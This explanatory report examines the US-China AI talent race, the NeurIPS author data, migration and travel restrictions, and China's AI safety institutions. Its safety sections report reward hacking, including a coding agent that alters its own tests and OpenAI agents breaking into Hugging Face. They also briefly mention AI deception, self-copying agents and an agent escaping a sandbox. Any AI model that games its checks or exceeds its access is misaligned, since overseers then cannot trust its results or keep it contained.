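Only 13 percent of the 2025 group earned their undergraduate degrees in the United States. The group's most common employer was Peking University, whereas in 2022 it was Google.

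### Inside and outside China

The study's percentages also show how much of this research Chinese-origin researchers do abroad. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that 5,903 of the 10,280 were of Chinese origin. The other numbers in this table are calculated from the published percentages, so they are approximate.

| Group | Researchers | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 5,903 | 57% |
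| First degree in China, working in China | about 4,070 | 40% |
| First degree in China, working abroad | about 1,830 | 18% |
| First degree elsewhere, working in China | about 100 | 1% |
| Everyone working in China | about 4,170 | 41% |

Ma and Yang report that China had a "net loss" of 1,729 researchers, which confirms the arithmetic. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the unrounded share working in China as 40.6 percent, or about 4,174 people. Subtracting those 4,174 from the 5,903 researchers of Chinese origin leaves exactly 1,729. The net loss is about 100 smaller than the number of Chinese-origin researchers abroad because about 100 people with foreign first degrees work in China.

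The match also shows that the "loss" of 1,729 researchers compares where people studied with where they work now. Many of them left China years ago to take a doctorate, so 1,729 is not the number who left in 2025. The study's ratio of 30 to 1 means that for every 30 Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States, one American-origin researcher worked in China. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1. Some newspapers wrongly reported the 30 to 1 ratio as a count of people moving in 2025.

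All of the growth in the Chinese-origin share between 2022 and 2025 came from researchers working in China. Ma and Yang traced 3,153 authors from the 2022 conference, of whom 1,460 were of Chinese origin. By the same calculation, Chinese-origin researchers working in China made up about 26 percent of the 2022 sample, and those working abroad made up about 20 percent. By 2025, those in China had risen to 40 percent and those abroad had fallen to 18 percent.

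### How far to trust the sample

Ma and Yang could trace only authors with sufficiently complete profiles, and those authors may not be typical. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* avoided this problem by using a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, which had almost 4,000 authors between them. It found that 51 percent of these researchers had started in China, six points lower than in the Carnegie study. It also found that 37 percent worked at Chinese organisations and 32 percent at American ones.

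The six-point difference between the two studies is probably too large to be chance. It may arise because Chinese-trained researchers are more likely to keep full profiles. If The Economist's figure is right for all 25,677 authors, then about 47 percent of the people Ma and Yang could not trace have Chinese first degrees. The studies agree much more closely on the share of Chinese-trained researchers who work in China (68 and 69 percent), and both find more researchers working in China than in the United States. By The Economist's figures, about 35 percent of the world's top researchers are Chinese-trained people working in China and 16 percent are Chinese-trained people working abroad.

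The method has also changed since 2022. That year MacroPolo, the think tank that began this series of studies, researched a random sample of 867 authors by hand, with a margin of error of 7 percent, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. Ma and Yang's larger sample for 2022 gives almost the same results for Chinese researchers. They put the share of Chinese origin at 46 percent, compared with MacroPolo's 47, and the share working in China at 27 percent, compared with 28. The change of method is therefore unlikely to explain the 14-point rise in the share working in China.

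A bigger weakness is that the study counts authors, not their contributions. A student who ran one experiment counts as much as the professor who had the idea, and a paper with ten authors can add ten people to the total. If Chinese teams put more names on each paper, the count would exaggerate their share. But long author lists don't explain China's lead, because The Economist also looked at lead authors and found that in 2025, for the first time, more papers had one based in China than in either America or Europe.

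NeurIPS is also only one conference, and researchers have different reasons to submit to it. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. Leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive companies. *Research and Development*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or size of several of their largest systems. Someone who spent 2025 improving one of those systems may have published nothing, and so would be missing from the study.

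This probably makes the American share of frontier research look too low, though no one can tell from published papers by how much. It could also help explain why Google lost first place to Peking University, since a company falls in this ranking if it publishes less. According to Hindustan Times, Ma and Yang acknowledge that their sample has too many academics and too few people from industry, but say this does not change the direction of the American and Chinese results.

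The results also depend on how exclusive the group is. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) separately studied researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation in 2022, roughly the top 2 percent of the field, and found that the United States was "far and away the leading destination" for them. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) adds that the United States lost first place as a source of researchers only when the count widened to the top 20 percent. The headline figures for 2025 describe the wider group, so they don't show whether China has also overtaken the United States in the top 2 percent.

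### Papers, patents and models

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, compares countries' output. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reports the Index's figures for countries' shares of publications, citations and patents, mostly for 2024. Ma has cited estimates of the number of researchers by the data firm Digital Science, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of his Washington Post article. The last column of this table is calculated here by dividing the Chinese figure by the American one.

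| Measure | China | United States | China for each 1 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted | 74.2% | 12.1% | 6.1 |
| Active AI researchers | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 |
| AI publications | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
| Citations of AI publications | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors, by workplace | 41% | 34% | 1.2 |
| Notable models in 2025 | 35 | 59 | 0.6 |

China's lead is largest in patents and number of researchers, and smallest on measures that are more selective about what they count. China has no lead in notable models, which also require money and computing power, and American companies have more of both.

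China writes less than a fifth of the world's AI papers but employs two fifths of NeurIPS authors. The main reason for the difference is that the index credits about three quarters of AI publications to neither China nor the United States, but only a quarter of NeurIPS authors work outside those two countries. Researchers everywhere apply AI to local problems and publish the results, while NeurIPS favours technical advances in machine learning itself. China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, in line with its share of NeurIPS authors.

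Papers and citations count toward the country where the work was done, so they should be compared with the 41 percent who work in China, not the 57 percent who trained there. Kaiming He's career shows how much this choice can matter. He studied at Tsinghua University and helped write the paper on "deep residual learning", a way of training very deep neural networks, at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Nature found the paper to be the most cited of this century, according to 凤凰网. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so a count of people by workplace would put him in the United States, though he did his most influential work in China for an American company.

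Citations are a rough guide to quality because, as MacroPolo's staff warned, survey articles collect them easily and groups of authors sometimes agree to cite one another. Patents are a worse guide to research. Fewer than 10 percent of Chinese AI patent applications are also filed abroad, according to the bank MUFG's newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026), so most have only had to satisfy Chinese examiners. American patents receive more than half of all citations from later AI patents.

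The headcount includes many people at the start of their careers. The Economist reports that 47 percent of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) reports another estimate with a similar total, 52,000 for 2024. That estimate includes 3,453 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences but only 992 at Tencent and 633 at Alibaba. Having many student and academic researchers will help China later, but it is weak evidence of who is developing today's strongest models.

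Some press figures from the same index differ. The Next Web (2026) reported that China had 23.2 percent of publications and 69.7 percent of patents. It also reported 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, but Stanford's own page lists 59 and 35, so The Next Web's other figures need checking too.

### Chinese-trained researchers in American laboratories

The 18 percent who work abroad matter most to the United States. The Economist found that about 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese undergraduate degree, as many as had an American one. If that share holds for the roughly 3,500 American-based researchers in the Carnegie sample, about 1,230 of them are of Chinese origin, or two thirds of the sample's Chinese researchers abroad.

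It is less clear whether the share is rising. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, MacroPolo's figures for 2022 were 38 percent of Chinese origin and 37 percent of American origin, which would imply a small fall since then. Ma and Yang found a rise of four points over the same period. The 2022 figure rests on a few hundred people, so the apparent fall may be sampling error. Ma and Yang's comparison is the better evidence.

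The leading companies don't publish where their researchers trained, and the available clues point in different directions:

- The Economist checked 483 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list included marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers may be higher.
- A leaked list of the first researchers in Meta's superintelligence laboratory described half of them as being from China. This was a small group of star recruits, and the description may not refer to their degrees.
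- In April 2026, social media users watching an OpenAI launch decided that at least half of the young Asian researchers beside its chief executive were ethnic Chinese. Appearance says nothing about where someone was born or trained.

Chinese-trained researchers write at least a third of the American work at NeurIPS, if each author counts equally. Nobody has as good a figure for the teams that build the largest American models.

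### The MacroPolo figures still in circulation

Very different numbers were still appearing in 2026. In June, The Indian Express reported that, according to MacroPolo's latest tracker, 38 percent of elite AI researchers were educated in China. It added that 72 percent of them worked in the United States and only 11 percent in China. If that were true, China would be losing almost nine in ten of the researchers it trains, whereas Ma and Yang found that it keeps about seven in ten.

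The figures come from "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which appeared on MacroPolo's archived website. MacroPolo probably did not write it, because the think tank closed in 2025 and its staff announced, in a notice above *Regional Dives* on the same site, that no new work would appear there. It is unclear who runs the site now.

Version 3.0 also claims that about 9,100 papers accepted at three conferences had 4,622 authors in total, or about one for every two papers. That is impossible, since NeurIPS alone had 9,617 authors in 2022. Version 3.0 also claims that China kept only 16 percent of its researchers in 2019, but The Economist, using MacroPolo's original data, puts the share at about a third.

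Someone probably relabelled old numbers. In MacroPolo's 2019 data, 11 percent of *all* top researchers, not 11 percent of Chinese-trained ones, worked in China. The 38 percent matches the 2022 share of top researchers *at American organisations* who had graduated from Chinese universities, which KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reported correctly. In the last genuine MacroPolo figures, also for 2022, 47 percent of top researchers were educated in China and 28 percent worked there. MIT Technology Review (2024) gives the 28 percent figure, and both figures fit the Carnegie study well.

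### Why more researchers stay in China

Ma and Yang give two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay: China's AI industry has more jobs for them, and American visa rules have made it harder to leave. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma calls the industry "formidable" and names DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as examples. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, he also thinks Chinese pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's. Stan reports that some Chinese AI and chip companies give engineers shares to keep them.

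The state also encourages researchers to return. Under its Qiming Plan, they can earn more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year and get research grants and help with housing. Young researchers who had moved back told The Economist that jobs, interesting work and family outweighed the fierce competition and long hours at Chinese companies. Some still thought America had the better research environment.

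Most of the change seems to come from people who never left China, or who left to study and came back. About three fifths of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree did their graduate studies in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Of those who took a graduate degree abroad, 28 percent had returned by 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019.

Most established Chinese researchers in America have stayed there. Matt Sheehan tracked 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American organisations and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had moved elsewhere. He called this "honestly quite surprising". The result is good evidence against a mass return, but it does not cover people who finished their doctorates after 2019 and had fewer ties to the country.

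The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, found that 145 of the 271 DeepSeek paper authors with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China.

China has had much less success recruiting foreigners. It has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large grants, as The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports, but about 97 percent of the researchers working in China took their first degree there. The equivalent share in the United States is 34 percent. China therefore depends almost entirely on its own universities, while the United States can recruit from around the world.

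### Limits on movement

Both governments now restrict where Chinese researchers can go. The American limits began in 2020, when President Trump suspended entry for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. His administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China. In his Washington Post article, Ma called for an end to the 2020 restrictions, arguing that American progress at the frontier depends heavily on Chinese talent.

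The full effect of the newer American measures may not show up for years, because many of the people in the 2025 data decided where to study long before those measures, as experts cautioned in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*.

China limits foreign travel by some people who work on AI. In 2025 officials told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, some senior staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long imposed such rules on nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, but rarely on staff at private companies. Officials decide whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, as well as their rank and employer.

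In September the government extended the approval rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg report published by The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules took effect on 15 September. According to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), they let officials bar people from leaving China on suspicion of breaking its rules on exports or technology sales, if the breach could endanger the country's industry or technology. If China adopts its proposed limits on exporting AI models, an engineer who shares a controlled training method with a foreign company could be barred from leaving.

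These measures came too late to explain much of the rise in the share of Chinese researchers who work in China, which was already well under way by 2022. From now on, both American and Chinese policy will leave more of them working in China. Each government fears that these researchers will take knowledge out of its country, so the US keeps some from entering and China keeps others from leaving.

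Beijing's policy could also backfire. The approval rule applies to people whom officials already consider important, so ambitious young engineers who want international careers have a reason to leave China before it applies to them.

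## Chinese work on AI safety, and what the research share implies

Only a small part of China's AI research is about preventing AI disasters. Concordia AI's spring 2024 report counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models over the previous six months. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. The papers covered subjects such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and testing whether models seek power.

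That count is more than two years old. AI Safety in China announced a new edition of the report in July 2026 and has covered newer papers on safer protein models and the risk that AI agents copy themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*.

The 2024 count of fifteen papers a month, or 180 a year, still gives a sense of scale. If China's share of NeurIPS papers matches its share of NeurIPS authors, researchers in China wrote about 2,400 of the papers at the 2025 conference alone, and they publish many more elsewhere. At the 2024 rate, work on frontier safety would make up a few percent of Chinese AI research at most. The share may have risen since, and a broader definition that included privacy or ordinary software security would make it larger.

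ChinaTalk argues that money is a bigger obstacle to AI safety work in China than ideology, and is the main one. It estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent Chinese groups have "basically no money". Foreign donors cannot simply fund a safety institute in Beijing, because Chinese charities must work under party leadership and a 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or find an approved Chinese partner.

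This leaves most of the work to state-backed institutes, none of which focuses mainly on safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest, but it also trains its own InternLM models. China has plenty of people who could do safety research, but few paid positions for them. According to ChinaTalk, a Chinese graduate who worries about AI can apply for little beyond a handful of jobs and poorly funded doctorates, so the concern remains "more of a hobby".

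### Two studies

In summer 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western frontier models against its red lines, using software from Britain's AI Security Institute to run evaluations. None of the models crossed a red line. Jack Clark reported in his newsletter, Import AI, that the findings resembled those of Western laboratories, and the study prompted his remark about shared safety risks.

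Similar tools make Chinese and British results easier to compare. But the study is evidence about only one laboratory and models that developers have since replaced. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called Chinese risk evaluation "far more nascent" than technical safety work in the United States and Britain.

The second study, from Alibaba's Qwen team in June 2026, dealt with reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. Colville describes an example in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, using points to measure how well it raced. The agent found that it could outscore human players by circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets, without ever finishing the race. A coding agent could similarly raise its score by changing the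 tests that check its code.

Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team looked for reliable ways to reward coding agents and found no complete solution. They concluded that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". OpenAI has named the same problem as a main cause of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. If the Qwen team is right, training cannot eliminate reward hacking, and developers will have to monitor and contain their agents. Alibaba announced models several times larger than its current ones three months after the team reached this conclusion.

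### Alarm, disagreement and doubt

Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi are among the leading Chinese scientists most alarmed by AI. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao described AI as a new species far more powerful than people and asked, "are we sure we can live with it?" (quoted by Singer and colleagues). In 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons" to protect them. MIRI also quotes him as saying at an April 2026 panel that there was still no "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough".

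Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, spoke on the same panel. He was more concerned with institutions and called existing agreements on AI "fragmented and not as effective as they should be".

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has changed his emphasis more than once. In 2015 he hoped that a machine "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. He later told an interviewer that it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear. He would like spending on risks to match spending on development, but doubts that it will. Logogram points out that BAAI has not produced much safety research.

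Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wants safety and ability to advance at the same rate, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" after the angle of the line on a graph. He also wants developers to build safety in from the start. His laboratory's main example is the model SafeWork-R1. Researchers there first trained it on written chains of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check. Logogram notes that this is close to how developers train frontier models, so it is unclear what makes the method safe by design.

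Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, has said that if people want intelligent machines, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'". In 2022 he argued that people had "already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", because nobody could reliably steer neural networks. But he dismissed the danger of people using AI to create weapons, which many of his colleagues take seriously. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the faults of those systems.

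These scientists are well known partly because they talk about safety, so they are not a representative sample of China's 51,000 active AI researchers. Their proposals are also less developed than their warnings. In a 2021 paper, Huang and six colleagues recommended evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by variation and selection, as a feasible way to give AI human values, but in the next paragraph they called the same task extremely difficult. Logogram suspects that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety mainly to appear farsighted, though that would be less true of Zeng or Huang, who have worked on the subject for years.

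### CnAISDA

Yao, Zeng, Xue and Zhou are all among the leaders of CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its AI safety institute. It has eight founding members, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026):

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- BAAI
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
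- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a body under the industry ministry

Published accounts date CnAISDA's start to either February or June 2025, and the evidence favours February. The network's website was already online when Stanford's DigiChina project published *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) on 6 February. Five days later CnAISDA held an event at the Paris AI summit, which Tsinghua's institute reported in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). MIRI gives June, possibly because Singer and colleagues' paper, which it cites, came out that month, but that paper puts the launch in February. The plan was older, since Zeng had shown a slide naming such a network at the United Nations in September 2024.

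CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes. China had no such body in November 2024, when an international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but China was not a member. In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. A year later it held a closed meeting where more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants discussed testing and standards. Yao presented his team's work on automated tests and named three main dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means people lose the habit of thinking for themselves.

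CnAISDA has few resources of its own. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. ChinaTalk's October 2026 account likewise describes CnAISDA as a network of people already employed elsewhere.

Politics partly explains this design. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had apparently competed to become the national institute, and a network let the government support them all without choosing one. Under this arrangement, no single institution is accountable for the safety of China's frontier models.

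CnAISDA's leading figures can reach officials. Xue advises the State Council, Zhou chairs the TC260 working group on AI safety, and an NDRC official has confirmed that the government backs the network. Singer and colleagues think Xi's warning to the Politburo in April 2025 suggests that the network may be influencing China's leaders. This is possible, but officials had already been planning much of what Xi asked for. Singer and colleagues also think the government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants a place in global talks.

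Party officials have shown newer signs of interest. Colville reports that they have been studying foreign theories of "catastrophic risks" from AI. When the Central Committee called for oversight of AI safety in 2024, some observers expected a national institute to provide it, but CnAISDA does not have that power.

### Three inferences from the research share

The claim that no global limit on AI can work without China largely follows from China's share of research. If every other country stopped advancing AI, about two fifths of the authors at the field's leading conference would still be working on it in China. Their results would also spread. Trivium China estimates that roughly 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese ones.

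American chip controls might keep Chinese training runs below an agreed limit for a while, even without China's consent. But good researchers find ways to do more with the same chips, so the controls would probably delay China less than they would a country with few researchers. China's importance to a global limit does not make it more likely to agree to one. The same reasoning applies to the United States, without which a global limit would fail even sooner.

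China's large share of AI research does not show whether the country is developing AI responsibly or recklessly. Most Chinese AI papers are not about safety, and those that are do not bind any company. The Qwen team's conclusion about reward hacking, for example, does not limit what Alibaba trains next. China does, however, have many researchers who could test dangerous models if officials required it.

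The Carnegie China study records where researchers took their first degree, not their political views or ties to the armed forces, so it does not support a third inference, that researchers of Chinese origin serve the aims of the Chinese state. An Indian who took a first degree in Beijing and now works in Toronto would count as being of Chinese origin.

About three in ten of the Chinese-origin researchers work outside China, and most of the established ones Sheehan tracked in America have stayed there. The Chinese government does not seem to assume that even scientists in China are loyal, since it now requires some of them to get permission before they travel.

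Governments can still have good reasons to investigate particular people. A researcher may have access to secret model weights, depend on a military employer, or have relatives in China whom officials could threaten. An investigator would have to check each of these separately, and a list of researchers' undergraduate degrees would not help much.

### What scientific contact achieves

Foreign ideas have already shaped Chinese safety work. Yao's circle became more interested in a national institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley summit in 2023. The safety pledge Chinese companies made in December 2024 closely follows one that international developers made in Seoul that May. Zhou worked for IBM in the United States for more than a decade, and he introduced his 45-degree line soon after METR, an American testing group, published a similar graph.

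Agreeing to safety commitments is easier than keeping them. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledge had fulfilled it by October 2025, though foreign companies' compliance was also uneven.

Some joint work continues despite political tension. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and to the previous edition. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In May 2026 Singapore also held an international meeting that led to a common list of research problems, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Such a list can help groups in different countries avoid repeating each other's work, even if they never write a paper together.

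Chinese-trained researchers abroad make this kind of exchange easier. Many can read research in both Chinese and English, and they may know people in China and abroad well enough to ask whether a surprising result is real. They could also pass on habits such as publishing failed safety tests. But few of them are likely to specialise in safety, so the benefit may be smaller than one would expect from their numbers.

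### The case for restrictions

American policymakers worry that cooperation on safety would improve abilities that China could use against the United States. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful to an army. A good test of hacking ability may contain working attacks, and a developer can use it to see which skills to train. Sharing such a test could therefore do harm even if everyone involved only wanted to make AI safer.

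Institutional ties add to this worry. Chinese companies must by law help the security services, as Remler stresses, and the PLA buys much of its AI from civilian suppliers. CCID, a member of CnAISDA, has a branch that works with the military industry and helps turn military-civilian innovations into products.

Research intended for defence can come under state control. Z.AI, for example, published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said were already public. According to Colville, the company later removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases. A foreign scientist who helps a Chinese laboratory look for such flaws cannot be sure who will learn of them first.

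These are strong reasons to withhold attack code, unpublished model weights and detailed tests for biological weapons, but much weaker reasons to avoid discussing how to tell whether an agent will stop when ordered to. A Chinese laboratory that got better at checking this would also make people in other countries safer.

Broad restrictions tend to discourage both kinds of exchange. In March 2025 the American government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying it with technology. The list does not forbid noncommercial contact, but AI Frontiers warns that the list's limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI and that it will discourage such contact. A scientist who isn't sure whether it is legal to discuss a test result will probably decline an invitation to do so. American researchers may then be slower to learn about a dangerous behaviour that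 a Chinese team has discovered.

Turning away researchers from China could harm the United States more than restricting meetings would. About a third of NeurIPS authors at American institutions took their first degree in China. Excluding the next generation would keep some knowledge from reaching China, but it would also leave more talented researchers working for Chinese laboratories.

Both governments could restrict dangerous material and still let scientists meet, though they would have to judge some cases individually. For instance, a report on how an agent escaped a sandbox would help other laboratories build better sandboxes, but it could also teach an attacker how to break out.
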